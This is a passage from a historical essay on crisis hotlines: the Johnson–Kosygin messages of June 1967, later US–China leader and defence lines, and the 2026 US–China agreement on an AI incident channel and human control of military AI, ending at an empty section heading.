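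Thompson knew Soviet officials well, but he was one of the advisers who had handled the crisis. No Soviet record shows that anyone in Moscow was alarmed about the planes before the message came. The planes had turned back anyway, and Chernyakov had known about them for an hour, although his report still had to go through the embassy's clerks and the foreign ministry. The hotline took the explanation directly to Kosygin, under Johnson's name, when Soviet ships might have been reporting the launch to Moscow.

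Johnson's explanation was also easier to believe than most of what the leaders told each other that week, because Kosygin could check it. Soviet ships could see whether the aircraft returned to their carriers, and the Egyptians could tell whether anyone had bombed them. If Johnson had been lying, Kosygin would have known within a couple of hours and would have been less likely to believe his next message.

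The hotline was then quiet until the morning of 10 June, when Kosygin used it to threaten military action over Syria.

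## The hotline on 10 June 1967: the Soviet threat over Syria

By 9 June 1967 Egypt and Jordan had accepted a cease-fire, and Syria had announced overnight that it would stop fighting too. Israel still attacked Syria that morning to capture the Golan Heights, from which Syrian guns had shelled Israeli villages. The Security Council passed another cease-fire resolution, but the Israeli advance continued.

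Moscow had been escalating its threats. On 7 June it warned Israel that it might break off relations. On 9 June the leaders of the communist states met in Moscow and promised to do "everything necessary" to help the Arabs if Israel did not stop and withdraw. Israel's representative at the UN told an American diplomat that the Soviets seemed to be putting statements on record before some unspecified action, according to a telegram in the Jewish Virtual Library. On 10 June the Soviet government broke off relations, and about two hours later, according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin used the hotline.

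The Americans were already pressing Israel. On the evening of 9 June Rusk told the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, Walworth Barbour, to see the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, and demand an effective cease-fire. Rusk argued that the Security Council would otherwise condemn Israel. Eban told Barbour that Israel hoped to stop within hours and did not intend to go on to Damascus. Barbour's report reached Washington at 2:50 a.m.

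### Six messages in three hours

The times below are in Washington time and come from the State Department's notes to the published messages. The notes do not show when Johnson's first two messages reached Moscow.

| Sender | Sent | Received | Translation reached Johnson | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 | Threatens action, "including military", if Israel does not stop |
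| Johnson | 9:39 | Not recorded | – | Israel has promised to stop and believes the firing is over |
| Kosygin | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 | That is untrue, and Israel is advancing towards Damascus |
| Johnson | 10:58 | Not recorded | – | Israel denies this and has accepted UN arrangements |
| Kosygin | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 | Damascus reports fighting near Kuneitra |
| Johnson | 11:58 | 11:59 | – | The fighting appears to be ending |

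Kosygin's first message complained that Israel had ignored the Security Council. He then wrote that a "very crucial moment" had arrived, which would force the Soviet Union "to adopt an independent decision" if the fighting did not stop in the next few hours. He said the Soviets were ready to do this, although it might lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". He added that some powers would benefit from such a clash, without naming them. He may have meant China, by then Moscow's bitter rival.

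The threat was harsh but left Kosygin options. He set no exact deadline and did not specify what the Soviet Union would do. He proposed that Johnson demand an Israeli cease-fire and said the Soviets would warn Israel that they would take "necessary actions", "including military", if it refused. He ended by asking for Johnson's views. Because the message was private, he could also have dropped the matter without public embarrassment.

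Johnson's advisers heard Kosygin's message in a sight translation. Thompson, who knew Russian, checked Kosygin's original text, which the hotline had delivered, to make sure that it included the word "military". Moscow had already broken off relations with Israel, and "necessary actions" alone could have meant sanctions or new arms deliveries. The word "military" meant that the premier of a nuclear power was writing about using force against a country that the United States supported.

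### Whether a polite answer would look weak

*Memorandum for the Record* (1968), by Harold Saunders of the National Security Council staff, records the recollections of the CIA director, Richard Helms. Besides Helms and Thompson, the group in the Situation Room included McNamara, Bundy, Walt Rostow, the lawyer and presidential adviser Clark Clifford, and Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state. Johnson ate breakfast there. Helms remembered that for the first couple of hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting.

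Some of Johnson's advisers wondered whether the Soviets really meant to send forces into the area, while others thought they might be testing the Americans. If it was a test, a polite reply could look like backing down. But a counter-threat would have forced Kosygin to act or retreat, and nobody in the room knew whether his complaint was justified. Thompson also worried that Moscow might suspect the Americans of wanting to overthrow the Syrian government. He told Davis in 1968 that he had been struck by how much more the Soviets cared about Syria's troubles than Egypt's.

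At 9:30 Johnson approved a calm reply that did not mention Kosygin's threat. It described Rusk's message of the night before and the Israeli assurance that had followed. Johnson said he had no means of reaching the Syrian government and hoped that Kosygin was appealing to it. The reply ended with news from Barbour, sent at 7:45, that the Israelis believed the firing had stopped.

Johnson was careful to attribute this last claim to the Israelis, and he had reason to, since people in the Situation Room thought Israel was probably still advancing. But he was using Israel's assurance to calm Kosygin, who had just threatened war, and the assurance turned out to be wrong.

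### An answer after five minutes

Kosygin's second message left Moscow at 9:44, five minutes after the recorded time of Johnson's reply. Despite the short interval, Kosygin was answering Johnson, unlike the Kaiser and the Tsar, whose messages crossed on 31 July 1914. He began "I have read your reply to our message" and rejected Johnson's claim that Israel had stopped firing. He wrote that the Soviet Union was in constant contact with Damascus, and that Israel was attacking towards the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks. He suggested that the American embassy in Syria could confirm this, although the United States no longer had an embassy there and Johnson had just told him that he could not reach the Syrian government.

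How Kosygin answered so fast is unclear. The teleprinter took roughly two and a half minutes to print Johnson's reply of about 160 words. If transmission started at 9:39, the Soviets had about two and a half minutes to translate the text, read it and compose an answer. More probably it ended at 9:39, or the clocks in the two capitals disagreed. Kosygin may also have been standing at the machine while an interpreter read aloud. His second message took eight minutes to arrive, twice as long as the first, although it was shorter. Perhaps he was still dictating when his operators began to type.

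His tone had also changed. He called the matter urgent and asked Johnson to use every possibility to stop the fighting, but he did not repeat the threat of military action or mention an independent decision. Davis's memorandum quotes the message as "action cannot be postponed", which sounds like a warning of imminent intervention. The published translation has "the matter" instead of "action".

### Finding out what Israel was doing

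Helms tried to reach friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus, but rumours were easier to find than witnesses. At 9:58 a telegram arrived from Morocco, whose king was on good terms with Washington. He wanted Johnson to know how much damage Israel's "punishing attack on Damascus" was doing. Damascus radio had announced the fall of Kuneitra, a town about 60 kilometres from the capital, before the Israelis entered it, so even people inside Syria were misinformed about the front.

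Katzenbach left the Situation Room early and received the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, at ten. He told Harman that the shooting had to stop at once and that the Soviets were "saber rattling". He also asked whether the fighting had in fact stopped, as reported. The Americans had passed that report on to Moscow, and their credibility there would suffer if it was wrong. Kosygin's second message, in which he called the report wrong, had arrived eight minutes before the meeting.

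Harman insisted that Israel was not moving on Damascus and did not intend to. He said the Syrians had used the cease-fire to destroy property on the Israeli side, and the Israeli army was taking the high ground to prevent them from doing so again. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had asked to meet General Odd Bull, the head of the UN's truce observers, to arrange a cease-fire. But when Katzenbach's colleague Eugene Rostow suggested letting UN personnel establish the facts, Harman's deputy objected that the Syrians did not allow observers on their side.

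The best news came from the televised Security Council meeting in New York, which showed that Israel had agreed to accept any arrangements Bull's representative suggested and regarded the cease-fire as already in effect. Bundy drafted a paragraph about this for Johnson's second message. In *Hotline message, LBJ to Kosygin, 6/10/67, 10.58 AM*, Johnson (1967) also passed on "categorical assurances" from Israel that it was not advancing on Damascus, and asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his influence with the Syrians. Johnson complained again about Nasser's story that American aircraft had joined the war.

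Kosygin ignored the complaint but answered the question. He wrote at 11:31 that Soviet officials had contacted Damascus on his instructions and learned that Israeli troops were still attacking near Kuneitra. He no longer claimed that they were advancing on the capital. He wanted the troops to return behind the armistice line once the fighting stopped, and proposed that he and Johnson stay in contact about it. Johnson's last message, approved at 11:54, was three sentences long.

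### Where the time went

Moscow waited a total of 152 minutes for the three American replies, counting from the moment when each Soviet message was sent.

| Stage, in minutes | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission from Moscow | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| Translation at sight | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Delivery to Johnson | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Deliberation until he approved a reply | 25 | 45 | 11 | 81 |
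| Approval to transmission | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| Total | 51 | 74 | 27 | 152 |

The advisers used more than half of this time to decide what to write. They also used part of the rest, since some could discuss a message while others were still preparing it. The longest wait, before the second reply, was useful because the announcement in the Security Council came during it. At 10:15 the Americans could have offered Kosygin little beyond another Israeli denial.

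The Soviets replied after five minutes and the next time after 33, far more quickly than on 6 June. As in the Liberty exchange, Kosygin was dealing with a question of fact.

### The Sixth Fleet turns east

While Johnson was briefly out of the room, McNamara asked whether the Sixth Fleet should turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms agreed. Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines watching the fleet would report at once that it had stopped circling and was heading east. When Johnson returned he said, "Yes, go ahead and do it", and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone.

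The fleet's movement let Johnson keep his messages polite without worrying about looking weak, because the ships would show that he was not intimidated. Two days earlier, after the attack on the Liberty, he had used the hotline to explain a flight of carrier aircraft so that Kosygin would not misread it. On 10 June he did not mention the fleet to Kosygin, counting on the Soviets to notice it and draw their own conclusion.

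The written order described the move as precautionary. The carriers were to steam at moderate speed towards a point roughly a hundred nautical miles west of the Israeli coast and not to go further east or south without permission. An amphibious squadron was to move to the waters off southern Crete. Commanders were not to tell the press the reason for the move.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's written order to the fleet bears the time 1522 Greenwich, which was 11:22 a.m. in Washington, and it only confirmed what McNamara had already said by telephone. Kosygin's third message left Moscow at 11:31 Washington time and reached Johnson at 11:43. These times conflict with Lester Velie's 1968 article in *Reader's Digest*. According to JTA's *'reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968), a news agency's summary of the article, Johnson sent the ships after Kosygin's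 third message, which would make the order a response to Soviet persistence.

The official record is therefore better supported. Velie interviewed participants, who might easily have confused the order of three messages a year later, and according to the summary he left out the hotline messages of 7 and 8 June. Helms was also remembering events from more than a year before, but the time on the order does not depend on his memory. That time shows only that McNamara picked up the telephone before 11:22.

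Some historians, including Michael Oren, credit the fleet with making the Soviets back down. Simon and Simon reject this, citing an article by the historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, who argue that the orders went out too late. The wording of the messages supports this argument. Kosygin had dropped his threat by 9:44, less than an hour after the meeting in the Situation Room began. For the fleet to have caused this, McNamara's order had to reach the ships, a submarine had to see them turn, and its report had to reach Kosygin, all within that time. The move could at most have discouraged him from renewing the threat later in the morning.

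### What Moscow had prepared

The best Soviet account is a secret speech that Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary of the Communist Party, gave to its Central Committee ten days after the war. The speech, *On Soviet Policy following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East* (Brezhnev, 1967), survives in a copy sent to the Polish leadership. Brezhnev said that the Syrian foreign minister had reported at 11:30 a.m. on 10 June that Israeli tanks were advancing towards Damascus. The Soviet leadership then ordered a missile cruiser and several submarines to the Syrian coast, broke off relations with Israel and wrote to Johnson.

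If Brezhnev meant Moscow time, more than four hours passed between Syria's appeal and Kosygin's first message, longer than the whole hotline exchange lasted. Simon and Simon write that the Soviet leaders argued intensely about how to defend Syria. According to older histories, the more belligerent Politburo members gave up intervention in return for the break with Israel. Simon and Simon object that the break came before the threat, so the break can hardly have been a substitute for the threat.

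Brezhnev claimed that the warnings had worked, because Johnson's answer reported Israel's willingness to stop and the offensive ended that evening. But Johnson's answer supports this less than Brezhnev suggested, since it described an urgent American message from the night before and an Israeli promise received at about three in the morning, nearly six hours before Kosygin wrote. Brezhnev also said that Johnson had taken an hour and a quarter to reply. The American log gives 51 minutes, and if Brezhnev were right, Johnson's reply would have arrived about twenty minutes after Kosygin had answered it.

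Ginor advises caution with the speech. The Wilson Center's *Brezhnev's Secret Six-Day War Speech* quotes her view that Brezhnev was defending his own role and that of his colleagues, though he disclosed important facts. The naval order is one of them. A cruiser and some submarines could not have stopped tanks on the Golan, but Brezhnev wanted to show how firmly the leadership had acted, so he had little reason to invent such a modest force.

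While Kosygin and Johnson discussed a cease-fire over the hotline, Kosygin was sending warships and Johnson was sending ships of the Sixth Fleet towards the same stretch of coast. Neither mentioned this to the other, although the line was meant to prevent military misunderstandings.

### Was the threat a bluff?

Ginor and Remez believe that the threat had a real plan behind it. In *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007) they argue that Moscow deliberately provoked the war and prepared a limited intervention, with air attacks and a naval landing in Israel. Israel's destruction of the Arab air forces on 5 June ruined most of this plan. They write on History News Network that the Soviets put the landing on hold and then used the threat of it over the hotline on 10 June "as a deterrent (which worked)". According to a review in HuffPost, one of their witnesses is Captain Khripunkov, a former Soviet naval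 officer, who wrote that on the first day of the war he received orders to lead a landing party of thirty "volunteers".

The Wilson Center volume *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*, edited by Yaacov Ro'i and Boris Morozov, opposes this thesis. It accepts that Moscow set off the crisis by sending Egypt and Syria a false report of Israeli troop concentrations, but argues that the Soviets did not intend to start a war. CIA analysts took a similar view on 9 June, estimating that the Soviets wanted above all to avoid a direct confrontation and were not suffering enough to abandon their usual caution.

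Khripunkov's account, if accurate, shows that someone had prepared a landing, but thirty men would have made no difference to the fighting in Syria. Sending a larger force was difficult. Brezhnev told the Central Committee that on the night of 6 June the Politburo had considered reinforcing Egypt but decided it could not send enough tanks and aircraft at short notice, partly because Israel had wrecked the airfields. Syria was nearer, but Soviet aircraft would have had to cross Turkey or Iran, both allied with the West. On 10 June a Soviet official in the UN secretariat mentioned such flights to an American diplomat but discounted them, though he would not rule out other military measures.

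That same day Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat at the UN, gave the clearest explanation of what might have triggered Soviet action. He told the American diplomat Richard Pedersen that the Soviet Union had commitments in the area too and would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. Pedersen thought Shevchenko meant some sort of military aid to Syria, and was more concerned to avoid a clash than to apply pressure.

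Shevchenko's account fits Kosygin's messages better than the idea that the Soviets had prepared an invasion or were making an empty threat. The Soviets feared for Damascus and the Syrian government. They probably had not decided what to do if the city was in danger, and they had only modest forces at hand. Kosygin's threat covered any continued fighting, but he dropped the matter once it became clear that Damascus was safe. His last message still described Israeli attacks near Kuneitra. Since Israel never marched on Damascus, nobody can know whether the Soviets would have sent troops.

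Simon and Simon think Soviet intentions matter less than the ultimatum's effect. They call the ultimatum reckless whether or not it was empty, and credit the peaceful outcome mainly to the level-headed American reaction. Johnson's reply deserves that credit, but Kosygin had already made it easier to stay calm by asking for Johnson's views.

### How much the hotline did

The messages had little effect on Israel's decision to stop. Johnson wrote in his first reply that Israeli officials were meeting General Bull, so Israel had turned to the UN before Katzenbach saw Harman. Barbour reported that evening that the Israelis had decided on an effective cease-fire before his last instructions from Washington arrived. He attributed the decision to their worsening position in the Security Council, the clear signs of American anxiety, and their need to extricate their overextended army from Syria. He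 wrote that they had played for time to a "hair raising proximity to brink" and thought they had got away with it.

American anxiety was one of those reasons, and Kosygin's threat increased it. On the evening of 9 June Johnson had told his advisers that the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, would not pay attention to any "imperialist pressures". By ten the next morning Katzenbach was demanding an immediate halt and citing the Soviets. Harman reported the conversation to his government, which may have made it more willing to accept whatever Bull proposed. The threat probably shortened the fighting by hours at most.

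The hotline did more to settle what was happening in Syria. Johnson and Kosygin each relied on a smaller ally that had a reason to mislead them, since Israel wanted time to finish its advance and Syria wanted Soviet help. At 9:44 Kosygin believed that Israeli tanks were heading for Damascus. Johnson passed on Israel's denial and asked him to consult the Syrians, and within about half an hour Kosygin was writing about a battle around Kuneitra instead. Neither could verify the other's information over the line, but by comparing their allies' accounts they established that the attack the Soviets feared most, on Damascus, was not happening.

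The hotline's speed also made the threat more alarming. If Kosygin's message had taken four hours, as Rusk's embassy telegram of 5 June did, it would have reached Johnson at about a quarter to one, when the fighting was nearly over, and might have caused little alarm. But Kosygin would also have waited those hours for an answer while his ships moved and the Syrians kept appealing for help.

Other useful information came too late to affect the exchange. The State Department received Pedersen's report of Shevchenko's remark about Damascus at 3:41 p.m., almost four hours after Johnson's last message, and passed it to the White House at 6:17. The KGB officer Boris Sedov had instructions to sound out the American official Raymond Garthoff over lunch about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but by then the exchange was over. Shevchenko had told Pedersen that the Soviet Union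 would respond if Israel took Damascus, which Kosygin left out of his first message. If Kosygin had included it at 8:48, Johnson could have denied an Israeli advance on the city in his first reply instead of his second.

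## The US–China crisis lines and the AI incident channel of 2026

When Kosygin threatened military action in June 1967, operators had been testing the hotline daily for almost four years. The United States and China had no line between their leaders until 1998. They have since built several, but on some of the occasions when one government most wanted to talk, the other did not answer.

### Lines for leaders and defence ministers

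President Bill Clinton and Chinese President Jiang Zemin agreed on a direct telephone line during Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement the following April, and the presidents first used the line in May 1998 to discuss India's nuclear tests. The line carries speech, so both leaders and their interpreters have to be on it at the same time, and one leader has to accept the other's call.

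The line's first emergency came a year later, on the night of 7 May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called the bombing a targeting error. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May.

The defence ministries had signed an agreement in January 1998 to hold regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but it gave them no way to reach each other in an emergency. They got their own secure telephone link in 2008, and the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first call that April. In 2015 the two militaries added a written procedure for using the link to notify each other of a crisis.

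### Hainan, April 2001

Shortly after 9 a.m. local time on Sunday 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with one of two Chinese fighters that were shadowing it about 110 kilometres southeast of the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3, a propeller-driven plane with 24 people on board, lost height and nearly crashed. About half an hour later it landed without permission at a Chinese military airfield on the island.

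The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. He spent the day trying to reach somebody with authority to talk to him. At about half past nine in the evening, some twelve hours after the collision, Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong met him and said the American plane had caused it. American diplomats first saw the crew on the night of 3 April.

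The Chinese government said that the EP-3 had turned suddenly into the fighter and then entered Chinese airspace without permission, and that the United States therefore owed China an apology. The Americans answered that a slow plane on a steady course in international airspace could hardly have rammed a fighter, and that its crew had sent distress calls before landing. They also complained that nobody had answered their own calls.

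The foreign ministry probably had little to tell Prueher during those twelve hours. It depended for its facts on armed forces that had just lost a pilot, and China's leaders still had to agree on a position, on a Sunday. The dispute over blame does not explain the delay. Kosygin had also been slow on 6 June 1967 because the Politburo had to approve his letters. As far as published accounts show, President George W. Bush did not try the leaders' line, and Jiang left on 4 April for a tour of Latin America.

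Prueher ended the affair on 11 April with a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for Wang's death and for the plane's landing without verbal clearance, and the crew flew home the next day. China returned the aircraft in pieces on 3 July, and Bush and Jiang spoke by telephone two days later. In September officials met on Guam under the 1998 agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision. Contacts between the two militaries recovered more slowly, because the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had begun approving them case by case.

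### The balloon of February 2023

By 2023 the defence link had existed for fifteen years. On 28 January that year, a large Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace over Alaska. It crossed western Canada and reached Idaho on 31 January. The Pentagon said it was a spy balloon. The Chinese government said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research and blown off course by the wind. On 3 February the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing and told China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, by telephone.

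An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. on Saturday 4 February (3:39 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing). The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. The Pentagon's spokesman, Patrick Ryder, announced the refusal on 7 February and said that lines between the militaries were particularly important at such moments.

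On 9 February, China's defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that China had not accepted the call because the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the militaries. He said they had insisted on using force against a civilian airship, which broke with international practice and set a bad precedent.

The two governments disagreed about what a defence line is for. Austin saw it as safety equipment for use in a crisis. The Chinese ministry saw a call between ministers as a form of cooperation, which it could withhold from a government that it believed had just wronged China. At a conference in Singapore that June, Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory. On that view, a better line would mostly make it safer for American forces to operate off the Chinese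 coast.

The refusal did little harm, since the balloon was already in the sea and Blinken and Wang had spoken the day before. The twelve hours of silence in 2001 were more serious, because the Americans did not know how China was treating the crew of a damaged plane full of secret equipment.

A text link would have worked differently in both cases. Kosygin's hotline messages reached Johnson whether or not Johnson wanted to talk, but a defence minister who declines a telephone call does not hear the caller's message.

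Relations between the militaries were already poor because China had cancelled three sets of military talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China also refused a meeting between Austin and Li in June 2023, citing the sanctions the United States had imposed on Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 to restore contact. Their top generals held a video call on 21 December. Austin spoke to the next Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, on 16 April 2024, more than fourteen months after his request to Wei.

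In November 2025, Pete Hegseth, by then the American secretary of war, met Dong in Malaysia. The Watch quotes Hegseth as saying that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels" to calm any problems that arose. They left the details for another meeting.

### Bessent's proposal

The AI incident channel came out of trade talks. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relays the Russian broadcaster RT, says Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. The concerns behind the proposal included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. That Sunday, Bessent said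 publicly that the two governments were discussing how to warn each other, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called the New York conversation the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks outside those consultations, in Geneva in May 2024, but held no follow-up meeting under Biden.

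The leaders themselves did not seem eager. On the morning of 24 September President Donald Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. A Chinese government spokesperson had just rejected a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow down the most advanced development, seeing it as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Xi was more careful at the White House that day. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him as saying that the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control".

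### Two versions of one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) shortly before midnight on 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) less than seven hours later. The American wording below is from Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

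| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
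| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The sentences match so closely that the negotiators must have shared a draft. Trump had been pushing the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He said afterwards that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and had mostly discussed its name when they did.

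The difference in wording is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for what others call AI. It could cause trouble if an official had to decide quickly whether an incident qualified. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, and on that reading almost nothing that went wrong in 2026 would count. The Chinese wording can't be read that narrowly, but it could cover a fault in any program that uses machine learning. Neither text defines "incident", and that omission matters more than the difference in wording.

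After its eight numbered points, the Chinese ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Tulsa Today's reprint of the American fact sheet does not mention a memorandum, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Huizhong Wu, also attributes it to the Chinese side. This reverses the positions of 2023, when Washington wanted the military line and Beijing would not use it. The Chinese text gives no date for signing and presents the memorandum separately from the incident channel. If an AI system disrupted a naval command network, it would be unclear which arrangement applied.

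### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The channel was still being set up six weeks later, when Bessent spoke on the evening of 10 November at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he said that, on Trump's instructions, his side had begun work on a new round of AI talks to protect both countries from the risks and prevent misunderstandings. He said Washington and Beijing were setting up direct channels so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

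He also wanted the two sides to compare how they test large models, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and careful management of differences, but he did not discuss the channel's design in the parts of his speech that Phoenix reported.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the main results of the trip, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

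Bessent gave a broad and a narrow version of the understanding in the same interview. In the broad version, people take part in any military decision that an AI system makes. In the narrow one, no major military operation starts without a person involved. Both navies have automatic guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order. Such a gun might break the broad rule, depending on whether its software counts as AI, but it would not break the narrow one. Cyber operations are harder to classify, since a single intrusion may look minor until it shuts something down.

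VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. China's public account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check the other's compliance.

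Biden and Xi had reached a firmer but narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons, but the only public source for its terms is a treasury secretary's television interview. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also signed a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

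Other American policies in the same weeks had different aims. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Frudd also mentions two Senate bills to preserve human judgement in warfare, which Congress has not passed. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead in AI and that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

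### What the governments have left open

VietNamNet noted that by the end of September neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would operate or which agency would use it. Bessent's November speech clarified the scope a little. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the proposed scope as serious incidents involving each country's own models. "Serious" remains undefined, and it is unclear whether the channel would cover a Chinese or American model that someone has downloaded and is running in a third country.

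The 1963 hotline agreement set out the practical details in an annex. No comparable document is public for the incident channel. The published texts do not specify whether it will carry speech or writing, who will staff it overnight, how soon a government must report an incident, or whether the other government may ask questions and expect answers.

The channel may also not connect the leaders at all. Bessent and He lead the talks, and Bloomberg's report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, describes their dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats. A warning might therefore go from the Treasury to a vice-premier's office and then up through officials who have to decide how serious it is. This would be sensible for most incidents, since neither president needs to hear about every compromised server.

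### Supporters and sceptics

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials using it might learn of an accident from the newspapers. He would have technical staff run the channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He thinks it could stay useful in periods of high tension if the two sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

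Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country might be enough to trigger use of the channel, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She wants both leaders told quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

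Supporters of the September agreement value it mostly for making contact routine. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contact and crisis-management mechanisms might make the leaders' good relations more durable. This is a reasonable hope, given how much of the relationship in 2026 depended on the two leaders getting on well. But the earlier lines did not become routine, which weakens the argument. The defence link had a written crisis procedure from 2015, and China still declined to use it eight years later.

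Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to reveal much. He still sees some use in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Trump expressed a similar reluctance on 26 September, when he said he would not share American advances with China because a country that is leading does not want to share.

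Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, supports the idea behind the Shenzhen understanding. He told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless there are clear limits. But he thinks nobody has worked out in enough detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should do this before an accident forces them to.

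The channel's place inside the trade talks may be its weakest point. It helps that Bessent and He meet often and already know each other, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. In 2022 China suspended military contacts over unrelated grievances. The trade truce that the leaders extended in September runs only until January. In late November the United States proposed new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026).

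It is not clear whether the exchange due in November took place. The Korea Times had taken the American phrase "by November" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the exchange took place, since Trump and Xi discussed AI there. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and that their teams were still settling the agenda and the participants. No public account of that session had emerged by the start of December. It was planned for the day after Thanksgiving, when few American officials work, so a postponement would not be surprising.

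Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December.

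## Why the channels worked in 1967 and failed in 1914

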